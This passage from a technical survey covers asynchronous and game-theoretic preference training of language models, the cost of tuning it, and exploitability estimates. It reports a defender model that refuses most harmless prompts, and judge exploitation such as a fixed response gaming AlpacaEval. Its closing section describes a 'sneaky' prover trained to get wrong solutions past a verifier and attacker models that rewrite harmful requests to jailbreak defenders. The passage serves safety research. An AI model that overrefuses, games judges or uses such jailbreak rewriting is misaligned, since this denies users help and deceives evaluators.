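The most favourable result comes from DORA with K = 3. In its training logs, responses from the current version were correct 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for the previous version. Hard problems take longer to answer, so their responses are more likely to be stale. When Hu and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty, the gap shrank to between 0 and 0.6 percentage points. They concluded that this much staleness does almost no harm.

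This test has two weaknesses. It compares the quality of the responses, but the question is how well a model learns from them. It also defines a problem's difficulty as the share of its 16 responses that were correct, then compares that same share. Two groups of problems with pass rates between 50 and 75 per cent will have similar average pass rates regardless of how staleness affects the responses.

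The better evidence is a 100-step training run in which the average reward under DORA stayed close to that of synchronous training. Partial rollouts with the same K ended with lower rewards, as did a system that was never more than one version behind. Since that system did worse than DORA, which could be up to three versions behind, something other than staleness must have affected the rewards, perhaps only chance.

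Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, got a much more worrying result when they made all the data stale by a fixed number of updates. In a test on Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary GRPO trained stably with fresh data but collapsed around step 220 with data 8 updates old, around step 150 at 16 and around step 130 at 32, and it did not recover. They then trained four models on data 16 updates old. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, and the column for other corrections shows the better of two existing methods for stale data.

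| Model | Fresh data | GRPO, 16 updates stale | Other corrections, 16 stale | GAC, 16 stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

Their explanation is that stale data makes the trainer repeat the same correction until it overshoots. The trainer keeps training on responses from before its recent updates, so consecutive gradients point in similar directions, whereas with fresh data they are almost unrelated. At a staleness of 8, the similarity between consecutive gradients rose sharply around step 180, about 40 steps before the reward fell.

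GAC (gradient alignment control) limits repeated steps by measuring the cosine similarity between each gradient and the previous one. If the similarity is at most 0.05, it leaves the update unchanged. Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks the part of the gradient that repeats the previous direction, so that at a similarity of 0.2 only a quarter of that part remains. At 0.3 or above, it skips the update. The success of this correction is evidence that repeated steps cause the collapse rather than merely accompany it.

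### Where the staleness comes from

A response can become stale while the model is writing it or while it waits to be used. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Suppose version 10 of the model writes the first half of a response, version 12 writes the second half, and the trainer uses the response at version 17. When the response is finished, its tokens are one version old on average, so its *generation staleness* is one. It then waits for five more versions, so its *waiting staleness* is five and its total staleness is six.

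Generation staleness and waiting staleness need different remedies. Generation staleness grows with the length of a response. Waiting staleness comes from a backlog that forms when generators produce more responses than the trainer can use, and this backlog doesn't speed up training. PACE, the system Li and colleagues built, discards the surplus. If 60 responses are waiting and the target is 40, it aims to reject a third of them.

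PACE rejects the stalest responses first, but it counts generation staleness less when the new weights give the text already written nearly the same probability as the old ones did. Rejecting by age alone would remove too many hard problems. With Qwen3 8B, it gave these results on six maths benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 97.0 |
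| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3 | 26.2 |
| PACE, ranking by total age | 39.2 | 26.5 |
| PACE, full method | 41.3 | 28.2 |

Asynchronous training speeds up steps more than it reduces total GPU time. PACE's steps were 3.4 times as fast as synchronous ones, but it cut the GPU time needed to match synchronous accuracy by only 47 per cent, or a factor of 1.9.

Stale data did more damage in longer interactions. When a 4-billion-parameter model alternated between reasoning and running code, synchronous training reached 45.1 per cent, unfiltered asynchronous training reached 29.2, and PACE, with its filter, reached 47.9. PACE had four processors for generation and the unfiltered run had only two, so not all of the difference is due to the filter. A conversation between an attacker and a defender also takes multiple turns, so stale data could cause a similarly large loss there.

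### Very stale data

Delays of 100 updates or more call for a different correction. *Importance weighting* multiplies a response's influence by

```
ρ  =  π_now(y) / π_old(y)
```

so a response that the current policy would write twice as often as the old one counts double. In principle, this makes old data as good as new on average. In practice, the weights vary enormously. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just one per cent more likely, ρ is about 21,000, and a single response can dominate the update.

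He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, use *group capping*, which limits the average weight of all responses to a prompt. If four responses have weights 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4 and the limit is 1.28, an existing method, TIC-GRPO, drops the last response because its weight is above the limit. The average weight is 1.5, so group capping multiplies all four weights by 1.28/1.5 = 0.85, which keeps the response and the direction of the group's update. With Qwen3 1.7B and data 128 updates old, group capping reached 59.0 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 55.4 for TIC-GRPO and 35.3 for ordinary GRPO. Without a delay, all three methods did about equally well.

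They also simulated a system in which longer responses arrive later, with average delays of about 140 to 160 updates. GAC did no better there than ordinary GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GAC averaged 35.6 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 36.1 for GRPO and 59.6 for group capping. GAC's inventors had tested it only up to a staleness of 32, so this result is consistent with their earlier success. Removing repeated steps may be enough only while the old responses resemble what the current policy would write.

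### Comparing the results

| Study | Staleness | Ordinary method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 1.7–8B | 5–7 updates on average without a limit | 0.5–1.3 points below synchronous | 0.4–1.1 points above |
| Li and colleagues, 8B | limit of about 8 | 4.7 points below | 0.2 points above |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.7–8B | exactly 16 | 3.5–7.4 points below | 0–0.5 points below |
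| Hu and colleagues, 32B | up to 3 versions | Reward close to synchronous | – |
| He and colleagues, 1.7B | exactly 128 | 35.3% on MATH500 | 59.0% on MATH500 |

Most of these results are consistent with each other. Ordinary methods lose a little at a staleness of about 5, several points at 8 to 16, and most of their gains beyond 100. At a staleness of up to about 16, a suitable correction recovers nearly all of the loss.

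DORA's result is harder to reconcile with the others, partly because it measures staleness in versions rather than updates. Each of its training steps splits 8,192 responses into 16 updates, so one version appears to equal 16 updates, and a limit of three versions about 48. Even its synchronous baseline is using data 15 updates old by the last update of each step, so the comparison is between somewhat stale and staler data. DORA also mixes fresh and old responses, with an average staleness of about one version, while Xu and colleagues made every response equally old. DORA's much larger model may also be more stable.

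The number of updates is a poor measure for comparing how stale the data is in different systems, because the effect of staleness should depend on how far the policy has moved since it generated the data. That distance also depends on the learning rate, batch size and KL penalty.

### Refreshing the generator at intervals

Staleness can also be deliberate. In *semi-online* training, the generator keeps its weights for several updates and then copies the trainer's. If it copies them every s updates, the data are (s − 1)/2 updates old on average. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that semi-online training did about as well as fully online training, which refreshes the generator after every update, on both maths and instruction-following tasks. Both did much better than training on a fixed set of responses from the original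 model.

This is encouraging for round-by-round schemes, which are an extreme form of semi-online training. DNO, for example, generates all the responses for a round before the first gradient step. A contrastive loss such as DPO's can handle these older responses better than a policy gradient can, because it fits a relation between two responses and doesn't require the current policy to have generated them. In mirror descent, the target is defined relative to π_t, so responses from π_t are the right data for the whole round.

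### Barriers and idle hardware with a second player

Each of these experiments trains a single policy, with no learning opponent. The claims below about two players are inferences from the measurements above, the update rules and simple arithmetic.

A round-by-round scheme can train asynchronously within a round, but not between rounds. When a round ends, the generators must finish or discard the responses still under way, load the new opponent and start again. Even a half-hour wait adds only 4 per cent to a 13-hour round, but if each round is a single gradient step, the wait comes after every update and training is synchronous again.

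Freezing one player while the other learns wastes more processor time. Suppose an attacker and a defender learn in turn, each with the same number of training processors. While the defender learns, the attacker still has to generate prompts, but its training processors are idle, so half of all training hardware is idle at any time. Both players can share one set of processors, but then their updates have to run one after the other.

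Alternation also uses only half of each conversation's value. The text contains moves by both players and could train both, yet only one of them is learning. Suppose that generation takes 60 seconds and one player's update 40:

```
alternating:               60 + 40 + 60 + 40  =  200 seconds for one update each
joint, shared processors:  60 + 40 + 40       =  140 seconds
joint, separate trainers:  60 + 40            =  100 seconds
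```

In joint training, a synchronous update of both players must wait for the slowest conversation. If one response in 100 is extremely long, about 6 per cent of conversations with three turns per player will contain one. Delays also add up within a conversation, because the attacker can't reply until the defender has finished.

### When the opponent has changed

When two players are learning, data can also become stale because the opponent has changed. For example, a defender may train on a reply it wrote only one update ago, but to a prompt from an attacker that has since changed ten times. In the preference game, the score then measures how well a response did against an old version of the opponent's policy.

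Rock-paper-scissors shows how much this can matter. Near the equilibrium, the policy's deviation can be written as a complex number z that rotates a little with each mirror descent update. If the win rates come from an opponent that is k updates old, then with β = 0

```
z_{t+1}  ≈  z_t  +  i·ω·z_{t−k}          with ω = 1/(2√3·η)
```

For small steps, the distance from equilibrium grows by a fraction of about (k + ½)·ω² per update, where k is how many updates old the opponent is. An opponent that is one update old therefore triples the growth rate. With η = 10 and an opponent that is five updates old, each loop leaves the policy about 2.6 times as far from equilibrium, instead of 10 per cent farther. Optimistic methods spiral inward because they extrapolate the opponent's next move, which has the opposite effect to a delay.

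The KL penalty can still stop the drift, but only with smaller steps, which correspond to larger values of η. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the update converges for η above about 0.47 when the opponent is current. A delay of five updates raises that limit to about 4.3. With the best η, reducing a small error tenfold takes about 440 updates with the delay, instead of 41. A system that ran updates twice as fast by accepting this delay would therefore take about five times as long to achieve the same reduction.

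The example is severe because each update moves the policy a long way. If a full loop took 10,000 updates, a delay of five would widen each loop by only about 2 per cent. Language model updates are usually small, so a short delay may do little harm in practice. As with a single learner, the harm depends mainly on how far the policies move during the delay. The widening also occurs only when preferences are cyclic, because otherwise the policies don't loop.

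When the players have different roles, training against old opponents probably hurts one side more. A defender should still be able to withstand an earlier attacker's attacks, and fictitious play trains against old opponents on purpose. The attacker is hurt more, because training on conversations with an earlier defender rewards it for tricks that the current defender may already refuse.

Importance weighting could in principle correct for both kinds of staleness, but it needs one ratio for the player's own text and another for the opponent's, and their product varies more than either ratio. A common estimate of how many fresh responses a weighted batch is equivalent to divides the batch size by the average squared weight. If each ratio has mean 1 and variance 1, a batch is equivalent to half as many fresh responses after correcting for one player, and a quarter as many after correcting for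 two with independent ratios. In the preference game, the current opponent could instead write new responses for the judge to compare with the stored ones, but this would require more generation and judging.

### Memory for two players

Joint training saves time but takes more memory. A model in training with the usual Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes for every parameter:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter |
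|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit precision | 2 |
| Gradients in 16-bit precision | 2 |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 |

A frozen model needs only the first 2 bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 GB during training and 16 GB when frozen, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 GB and 140 GB.

Suppose that both players start from the same model, which is also their reference policy, and that the judge is a frozen model of the same size. In the shared-weight design, one model plays both roles, with different instructions for each.

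| Design | Models in training | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | Opponent, reference, judge | 22 | 176 GB | 1,540 GB |
| Joint | 2 | Reference, judge | 36 | 288 GB | 2,520 GB |
| Shared weights | 1 | Reference, judge | 20 | 160 GB | 1,400 GB |

At 8 billion parameters, these totals require at least three, four and two 80 GB processors. At 70 billion, they require 20, 32 and 18. Real runs need more memory because the totals leave out the intermediate results that processors store during generation and training. PPO would also train a critic for each learning player, raising the joint design's total at 8 billion parameters from 288 to 544 GB.

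Alternation requires storage that the table doesn't show. To resume training a paused player, the system must keep that player's full-precision weights and running averages, which take 96 GB at 8 billion parameters. These can be kept in main memory. Moving them to or from the processors takes about five seconds at 20 GB per second, which is negligible if the players swap every few hours but substantial if they swap after every update.

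Asynchronous generation needs extra copies of the weights. One separate generator for each learning player adds 32 GB to the joint design at 8 billion parameters and 280 GB at 70 billion. Keeping three versions of each generator, as DORA might with K = 3, would add 96 GB and 840 GB instead.

In the tables above, joint training takes 64 per cent more memory than alternation. If it halves the running time, memory multiplied by time is 18 per cent lower. Joint training is therefore the better choice if a laboratory can get enough processors. Otherwise, it can still do the run by alternating. Sharing weights takes the least memory and never freezes a player, but an update that improves one role can damage the other.

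Smaller optimiser states reduce the difference. The version of Adam used by He and colleagues stores its running averages in 8 bits, which cuts the 16 bytes per parameter to about 10. Adapters reduce the difference much more. Two typical LoRA adapters need only about 1.3 GB in total during training, and both can use the same frozen 8-billion-parameter model, which also serves as the reference policy when run without an adapter. With a separate judge, the total is about 33 GB, so at this scale two players can train jointly on a single 80 GB processor if the batches are small enough.

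## Sensitivity to settings, and the lack of a measure of progress

Fine-tuning a language model requires choosing a learning rate, a batch size and a KL coefficient. A game solver adds several more settings, and with poor values, a method that converges in theory can make the model worse. In Nan and colleagues' runs with INPO, reducing η to about an eighth of its value, along with β, turned a 19-point gain into a 5-point loss.

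Developers normally choose settings by trying several values and comparing the results. This is harder in a game because they would like to compare exploitability, which takes a lot of compute to estimate for a language model.

### What each setting does

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | Policy circles, or exploits the judge's errors | Policy stays near the reference whatever the judge prefers |
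| Step size, 1/η | Progress takes too many rounds | Policy overreacts to the current opponent |
| Inner-loop length (gradient steps per round) | Update is incomplete | Rounds are slow, data grow stale, and the policy may overfit to one opponent |
| Interval between reference updates | Reference follows the policy and no longer holds it back | Policy stays at a biased equilibrium |
| Mixture coefficient (weight of the reference policy in the opponent) | Self-play, which can circle | Best response to a fixed opponent |
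| Defender updates per attacker update | Attacker nearly always wins | Attacker nearly always loses |

The ratio of updates matters only when separate models play the two roles. GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all have the same score, so a lopsided contest provides little training signal. With eight attempts per group, an attacker that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has both a success and a failure in only about 8 per cent of groups, compared with 99 per cent if it succeeds half the time. An attacker that falls far behind therefore learns more slowly, which makes it hard to catch up.

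In this literature, theorists often use "learning rate" to mean 1/η, and engineers to mean the optimiser setting that scales the change in the weights at each gradient step. When the inner loop stops early, the effects of changing either rate or the number of gradient steps can be hard to tell apart.

### Why weaker regularisation needs smaller steps

Lowering β reduces the bias of the regularised equilibrium but makes circling harder to stop. The table shows both effects in rock-paper-scissors. The bias column uses a reference policy of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the other columns describe mirror descent near the equilibrium with a uniform reference policy.

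| β | Best opponent's win rate against the regularised equilibrium | Smallest η that converges | Change in distance per round at η = 1 | Rounds for a tenfold reduction at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.47 | −5.5% | 41 |
| 0.03 | 51.2% | 1.4 | +1.2% | 430 |
| 0.01 | 50.4% | 4.2 | +3.1% | 3,800 |

At η = 1, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.03 makes the policy spiral outward instead of inward. To restore convergence, η has to increase roughly in proportion to 1/β. The pull towards the reference in each round is β/η, so it then shrinks roughly with the square of β, and the number of rounds needed grows by the same factor. In a sweep of β at a fixed η, weak regularisation would seem not to work, although it only needs smaller steps (a larger η) and more rounds.

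In theory, the mixture coefficient also depends on the other settings. In Nash-MD it equals β/η, and under the schedule in the convergence proof it is 2/(t + 2) in round t, so it falls from 0.125 in round 14 to 0.0002 in round 10,000. In their language model experiments, Munos and colleagues keep the coefficient constant and tune it separately from β. They suggest letting it decay in future work.

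More elaborate games have more of these dependencies. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds two players to the preference game. One changes the judge's preferences by up to a limit ρ, so that the policy has to do well even if the judge is somewhat wrong. The other sets the penalty for exceeding that limit. The paper's convergence bound contains a worst-case factor of β · e^(1/β), which is about 2,200 at β = 0.1 and 24 million at β = 0.05. Halving ρ multiplies the bound on the number of steps by at least eight.

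Unless a further condition holds, the bound also allows a permanent error of at least ρ/(4β). With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the values in one of their experiments, this equals 1, which is the entire range of possible win rates. Reducing it to 0.05 would require β = 1, but training could then change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 2.7. Their method did far better than this on small games, so the bound is a poor guide to choosing β.

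### The mixture-coefficient sweep of 2023

In 2023, Munos and colleagues tested how closely the opponent should resemble the reference policy when training a model to summarise Reddit posts. They started from a T5X-L language model already trained on example summaries, and used a 3-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. Each run took 10,000 steps with β = 0.008. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the finished models in pairs, using 2,000 samples per pair.

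The table shows Nash-MD's win rates against the starting model and against a baseline trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model. The last column gives the highest win rate any of the other 13 models achieved against Nash-MD.

| Mixture coefficient | Against starting model | Against ordinary baseline | Strongest rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 59.2% |
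| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 85.2% |

Large coefficients clearly gave worse results. With a coefficient of 1, the policy trained only against the starting model. It beat that model 94 per cent of the time but won 15 per cent of comparisons with the baseline. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited the preference model by overfitting to this one opponent.

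The evidence for 0.125 in particular is weaker. Against the baseline, the model with a coefficient of 0.25 did 8 points worse than the one at 0.125 and 4 points worse than the one at 0.375. Each figure has a 95 per cent margin of at most 2.3 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the dip. There is no obvious reason for performance to fall and then rise again as the coefficient increases, so variation between training runs is a more likely cause. The sweep supports using a small positive coefficient but doesn't show exactly how small it should be.

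Munos and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps for all their game-based methods. They say this may explain why some of their results differ from those of a later study that tuned each method separately.

### Learning rates and later sweeps

In their re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), Tsai and colleagues tried two optimiser learning rates, 5 × 10^−5 and 5 × 10^−6, in the first round of each experiment and kept the better one. The choice changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4, by 5 to 10 points. Most of the DNO runs did better at the lower rate, as did DPO on a fixed dataset, while supervised fine-tuning did better at the higher rate. Methods that don't solve a game are therefore sensitive to the learning rate too, but a game solver also reuses the chosen rate in later rounds, where another value might work better.

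A search over two learning rates may not be enough. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), another no-regret method, raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.0 to 32.8 per cent. In experiments by Tsai and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 8B model's rate fell slightly after SPPO training, from 31.7 to 31.3 per cent. The two experiments used different starting models, judges and opponents, so tuning may not be the only reason their results differ. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about SPPO from their runs.

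Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the preference game to several opponents. In the main version of their method, MNPO, the opponents are earlier checkpoints of the same model, each with its own weight. They searched six values for each of two weights and five values of η, which would make 180 combinations if tested together. They report that the best settings varied between base models, and between rounds for the same model.

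They also found that gradually raising the regularisation coefficient during training limited degradation. This conflicts with the aim of reaching the original equilibrium, which requires β to fall. The number of players, which they count so as to include the policy itself, is another setting:

| Number of players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

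With Gemma 2 9B, MNPO beat INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.2 points on Arena-Hard. But Wu and colleagues searched for good MNPO settings, while they ran INPO with the settings from its original paper, which used a different base model. Part of the lead could come from tuning, especially since changing the learning rate alone moved results by 5 to 10 points in the DNO experiments.

A badly chosen setting can also make a safeguard harmful. Ahmed and colleagues trained policies to withstand judge errors within budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, using 60 small games with three responses each. When the errors stayed within the training budget, the worst-case payoff was 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 higher, respectively, than with a Nash-MD-style method that trusted the judge. But when the errors stayed within 0.05 or 0.1, the policy trained for 0.4 did worse on average than the one with no protection.

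### Which sensitivities are specific to games

Ordinary reinforcement learning also depends on the KL coefficient, but its values can't be reused directly in game-based methods. Munos and colleagues chose β = 0.05 for their ordinary baseline after trying five values, and β = 0.008 for the game-based methods after trying four. Much of this difference may come from measuring reward and win rate in different units. When two responses are nearly equal, a small difference in their Bradley–Terry rewards changes the win rate by about a quarter as much, so a coefficient of 0.05 on the reward scale corresponds to roughly 0.0125 on the win-rate scale.

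An experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps separate the penalty's two purposes. Removing the penalty lowered INPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.2 points when the judge was a Bradley–Terry reward model and by 1.0 point when it was a preference model. A reward model can't have circular preferences, so the penalty can't have helped there by stopping the policy from going in circles. It probably helped by limiting how much the policy exploited the judge's errors, which is a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning too. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that the penalty mattered more with the preference model, where circular preferences were possible.

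The interaction between β and η is more specific to games. Against a fixed reward, exact mirror descent with a smaller β still approaches its target as long as η is at least as large as β. In a circular game, reducing β can move the policy away from the target unless η also rises. Training on a fixed reward involves no opponent, so it has no counterpart to the mixture coefficient or the ratio of updates.

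### The tuning bill

Testing every combination of four settings at three values each takes 3^4 = 81 runs. At 40 hours per three-round DNO run, that would take 3,240 hours, or 135 days. Running each combination with three random seeds would take more than a year.

But unlike rounds, these runs can happen at the same time. With 324 processors, the grid would take 40 hours. It would use about 13,000 GPU-hours and about 5 million judging calls. The GPU-hours would cost $19,000 to $39,000 at Epoch AI's assumed prices. A large laboratory could easily pay for this. With 20 rounds of 100,000 GPU-hours each, the same grid would take 162 million GPU-hours and cost at least $240 million.

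Varying one setting at a time would need only nine runs, but would miss interactions such as the one between β and η. Another way to save compute is to stop weak runs after one round. This can discard the eventual winner, as two runs with Mistral 7B by Tsai and colleagues show:

| Model that scored the responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 16.4 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
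| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 13.6 | 18.4 |

These are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o. A developer who kept only the better run after the first round would have chosen the one that finished with the lower win rate.

Noise makes a large grid less informative. In one of Tsai and colleagues' evaluations, a plain win rate had a standard error of 1.76 points. If all 81 combinations were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the highest-scoring one would still appear about 4.3 points above average. Testing every model on the same prompts reduces this effect, but variation between training runs increases it. Retraining the few best combinations with new seeds and testing them on new prompts would correct most of the upward bias in the top score.

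### Whether settings transfer from small models

Tuning on a small model is the obvious way to save compute. In principle, β, η and the mixture coefficient should transfer best to a larger model, because they refer to probabilities and win rates, which mean the same thing at any model size. The optimiser's learning rate, the inner-loop length and the interval between reference updates depend on how far one gradient step moves the policy, which varies from model to model.

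There is little evidence that the same value of η works across models. Wu and colleagues settled on η = 0.0075 for Gemma 2 9B, and the same value worked well in Nan and colleagues' INPO runs with Llama 3 8B. But the two models are about the same size, and Wu and colleagues started from INPO's settings.

Some choices failed to transfer even between models of similar size. Tsai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning before DNO made almost no difference to the final win rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which was 44.9 per cent with it and 45.3 per cent without it. For Mistral 7B, it reduced the win rate from 18.4 to 12.6 per cent. Small models may still be useful for ruling out settings that make training diverge, but the remaining candidates need at least a short test on the large model.

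### Why training curves can hide failure

A model's win rate against itself is always 50 per cent, so it would not have revealed that mirror descent was spiralling away from the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors.

When the opponent is a separate model, the win rate changes during training but is hard to interpret. If an attacker's success rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the defender may have improved, or the attacker may have settled on a few tricks that no longer work. Comparing each policy with the previous one also doesn't reveal whether the policies are cycling through the same strategies.

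The training loss also can't be compared across rounds, because each round sets a new target. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward curve can mislead when the policy exploits the judge, but it measures the same quantity throughout training.

### Estimating exploitability with a trained adversary

A developer can estimate exploitability by training an opponent for this purpose:

```
freeze the policy π
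train an adversary by reinforcement learning,
    with its win rate against π as the reward
measure the adversary's win rate on new prompts
exploitability of π  ≥  that win rate − 1/2
```

The measured win rate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, because a better adversary might win more often. Measuring it takes little compute, since 1,600 independent comparisons give a standard error of at most 1.25 percentage points. Training the adversary is a best-response computation, so doing it after every round could double the compute a run needs. The adversary also has its own settings, so if it wins only half its comparisons, the policy may be at equilibrium or the adversary may have been trained with the wrong learning rate.

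This makes it risky to compare two policies by their measured exploitability. Suppose the adversary's gain follows the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found for ordinary reinforcement learning, with B = 2:

| | True exploitability | GPU-hours to find half of it | Found after 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 points | 3,000 | 1 point |
| Policy 2 | 8 points | 1,000 | 4 points |

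Policy 1 appears much safer but is the more exploitable of the two. Training each adversary until its win rate stops rising reduces the risk of this error but takes more compute.

An adversary can also find flaws in the judge instead of the policy. Tsai and colleagues cite an attack in which a model that gave the same specially written response to every prompt reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. This is a real weakness of the opponent in the game defined by that judge, but it gives almost no evidence about whether people would prefer the adversary's response. A KL penalty can keep the adversary closer to sensible text, but the estimate then depends on the size of the penalty.

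An adversary that needs no training takes less compute. For each prompt, it samples several responses from an existing model and picks the one that the judge most often prefers to the policy's responses. New comparisons then measure the chosen responses' win rate. This also gives a lower bound, but it misses winning responses that the existing model rarely generates.

Zhang et al. and Wu et al. both define success by the duality gap but evaluate their language models on benchmarks. Ahmed et al. compute the exact worst case only for games with three responses.

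### Other models as opponents

A round-robin tournament uses existing models as adversaries. In the tournament run by Munos and colleagues, no other model won more than 47 per cent of its comparisons with the model trained at a coefficient of 0.125, so the best lower bound this pool gives on that model's exploitability is zero. But all 14 models came from the same starting model, and most were trained with the same judge, so they may share weaknesses that none of them can exploit.

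In the tournament, the judge's preferences were circular only among four nearly equal models, and each circle includes at least one margin too small to distinguish from sampling error. In a separate summarisation experiment, Ahmed and colleagues looked for circles among individual responses and found that only 1.4 per cent of sets of three formed one under their judge, PairRM. If circles are this rare, a rising win rate against a strong fixed opponent is a reasonable sign of progress.

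The choice of fixed opponent still matters. Nash-MD's win rates against the starting model stayed between 96 and 99 per cent for every coefficient from 0 to 0.75, but its win rates against the ordinary baseline ranged from 28 to 60 per cent. A developer who tested only against the starting model would have missed most of the difference between coefficients.

Which model looks better can depend on the opponent, even when both opponents are strong. In the last round of Tsai and colleagues' Mistral run, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 13.6 to 18.4 per cent against GPT-4o but fell from 38.7 to 38.2 per cent against GPT-4-0613. For Llama, DPO on a fixed dataset scored 4.6 points lower than the second round of DNO against GPT-4o but 1.5 points higher against GPT-4-0613.

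### Other judges and benchmarks

Testing with a judge not used in training helps detect exploitation of the training judge. In experiments by Munos and colleagues, the self-play model beat the ordinary baseline 74 per cent of the time according to the preference model used to train it, but 49 per cent according to PaLM 2. The first figure includes the KL penalties, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make the training judge a poor basis for choosing settings.

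Independent judges disagree with each other as well. Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise posts, using two budgets for the judge's errors, and compared it with Nash-MD under three judges:

| Budget ρ in training | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The larger budget scored 8 points worse with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24 points better with Nemotron 3. Choosing a setting with either judge alone would tune the model to that judge's preferences. MNPO's lead over INPO also varied with the judge, from 4.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo to 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini.

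A win rate can also rise because responses get longer, without any real improvement. The average response from Tsai and colleagues' Mistral model grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds, and the length adjustment may not fully correct for growth this large.

Academic benchmarks don't need a judge when their answers can be checked automatically. They are useful for detecting damage to a model's general abilities, but they don't measure whether another policy could beat the model, and small differences in scores mean little. For example, on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, which has 30 problems, MNPO scored 3.33 per cent and INPO scored zero, a difference of one correct answer.

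## Attacker and defender models trained in turn or together

Safety training is a good case for comparing training in rounds with joint training, because research groups have tried both on the same 7-billion-parameter model. In all of their methods, an attacker rewrites a harmful seed request, the defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed, and a judge scores the answer. The defender also has to answer harmless requests, since it could otherwise win by refusing everything. In most of the methods, the attacker rewrites these too, to make them look suspicious.

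The results below use two measures from WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests. *Attack success* is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and *compliance* is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers. Good safety training lowers attack success a lot and compliance very little.

### Long rounds

Lifelong safety alignment (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) couples the attacker and defender most loosely. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as running two rounds, freezing one model while the other learns, and retraining the defender from scratch each time. The method trains by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates many outputs, a filter discards the failures, and the model learns to imitate the rest through supervised training. Restarting the defender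 stops damage in one round from carrying over to the next, but the defender then has to relearn everything in the second round.

In tests by Paulus and colleagues, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the released 8-billion-parameter defender 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for their own joint method, AdvGame. But the released defender answered only 11 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 70 per cent for AdvGame, and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.0. The two defenders started from slightly different Llama models. The comparison does not show that training in rounds caused the refusals, because a poor mix of harmful and harmless training data could cause them under any schedule.

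Prover-verifier training, an earlier two-model game, also ran in rounds. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to maths problems were correct, then trained provers against it. A "helpful" prover earned reward when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's work. Rounds suit this game because the verifier learns from labelled solutions, which the provers have to write first.

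### Switching every 10 or 15 steps

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) switches much more often. The defender and attacker take turns training for 15 steps while the other is frozen, starting with the defender. Each role has four GPUs. Runs stop at step 200, which makes about 13 phases if the count includes both players' steps. Before the game, the attacker gets supervised training on examples of 20 rewriting styles, because an ordinary Llama model mostly refuses to write attacks.

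With Qwen2.5 7B, attack success fell from 70.1 to 19.8 per cent, while compliance fell only from 99.2 to 96.8 per cent. With Qwen2.5 14B, attack success fell from 58.3 to 7.6 per cent and compliance from 100 to 94.4 per cent.

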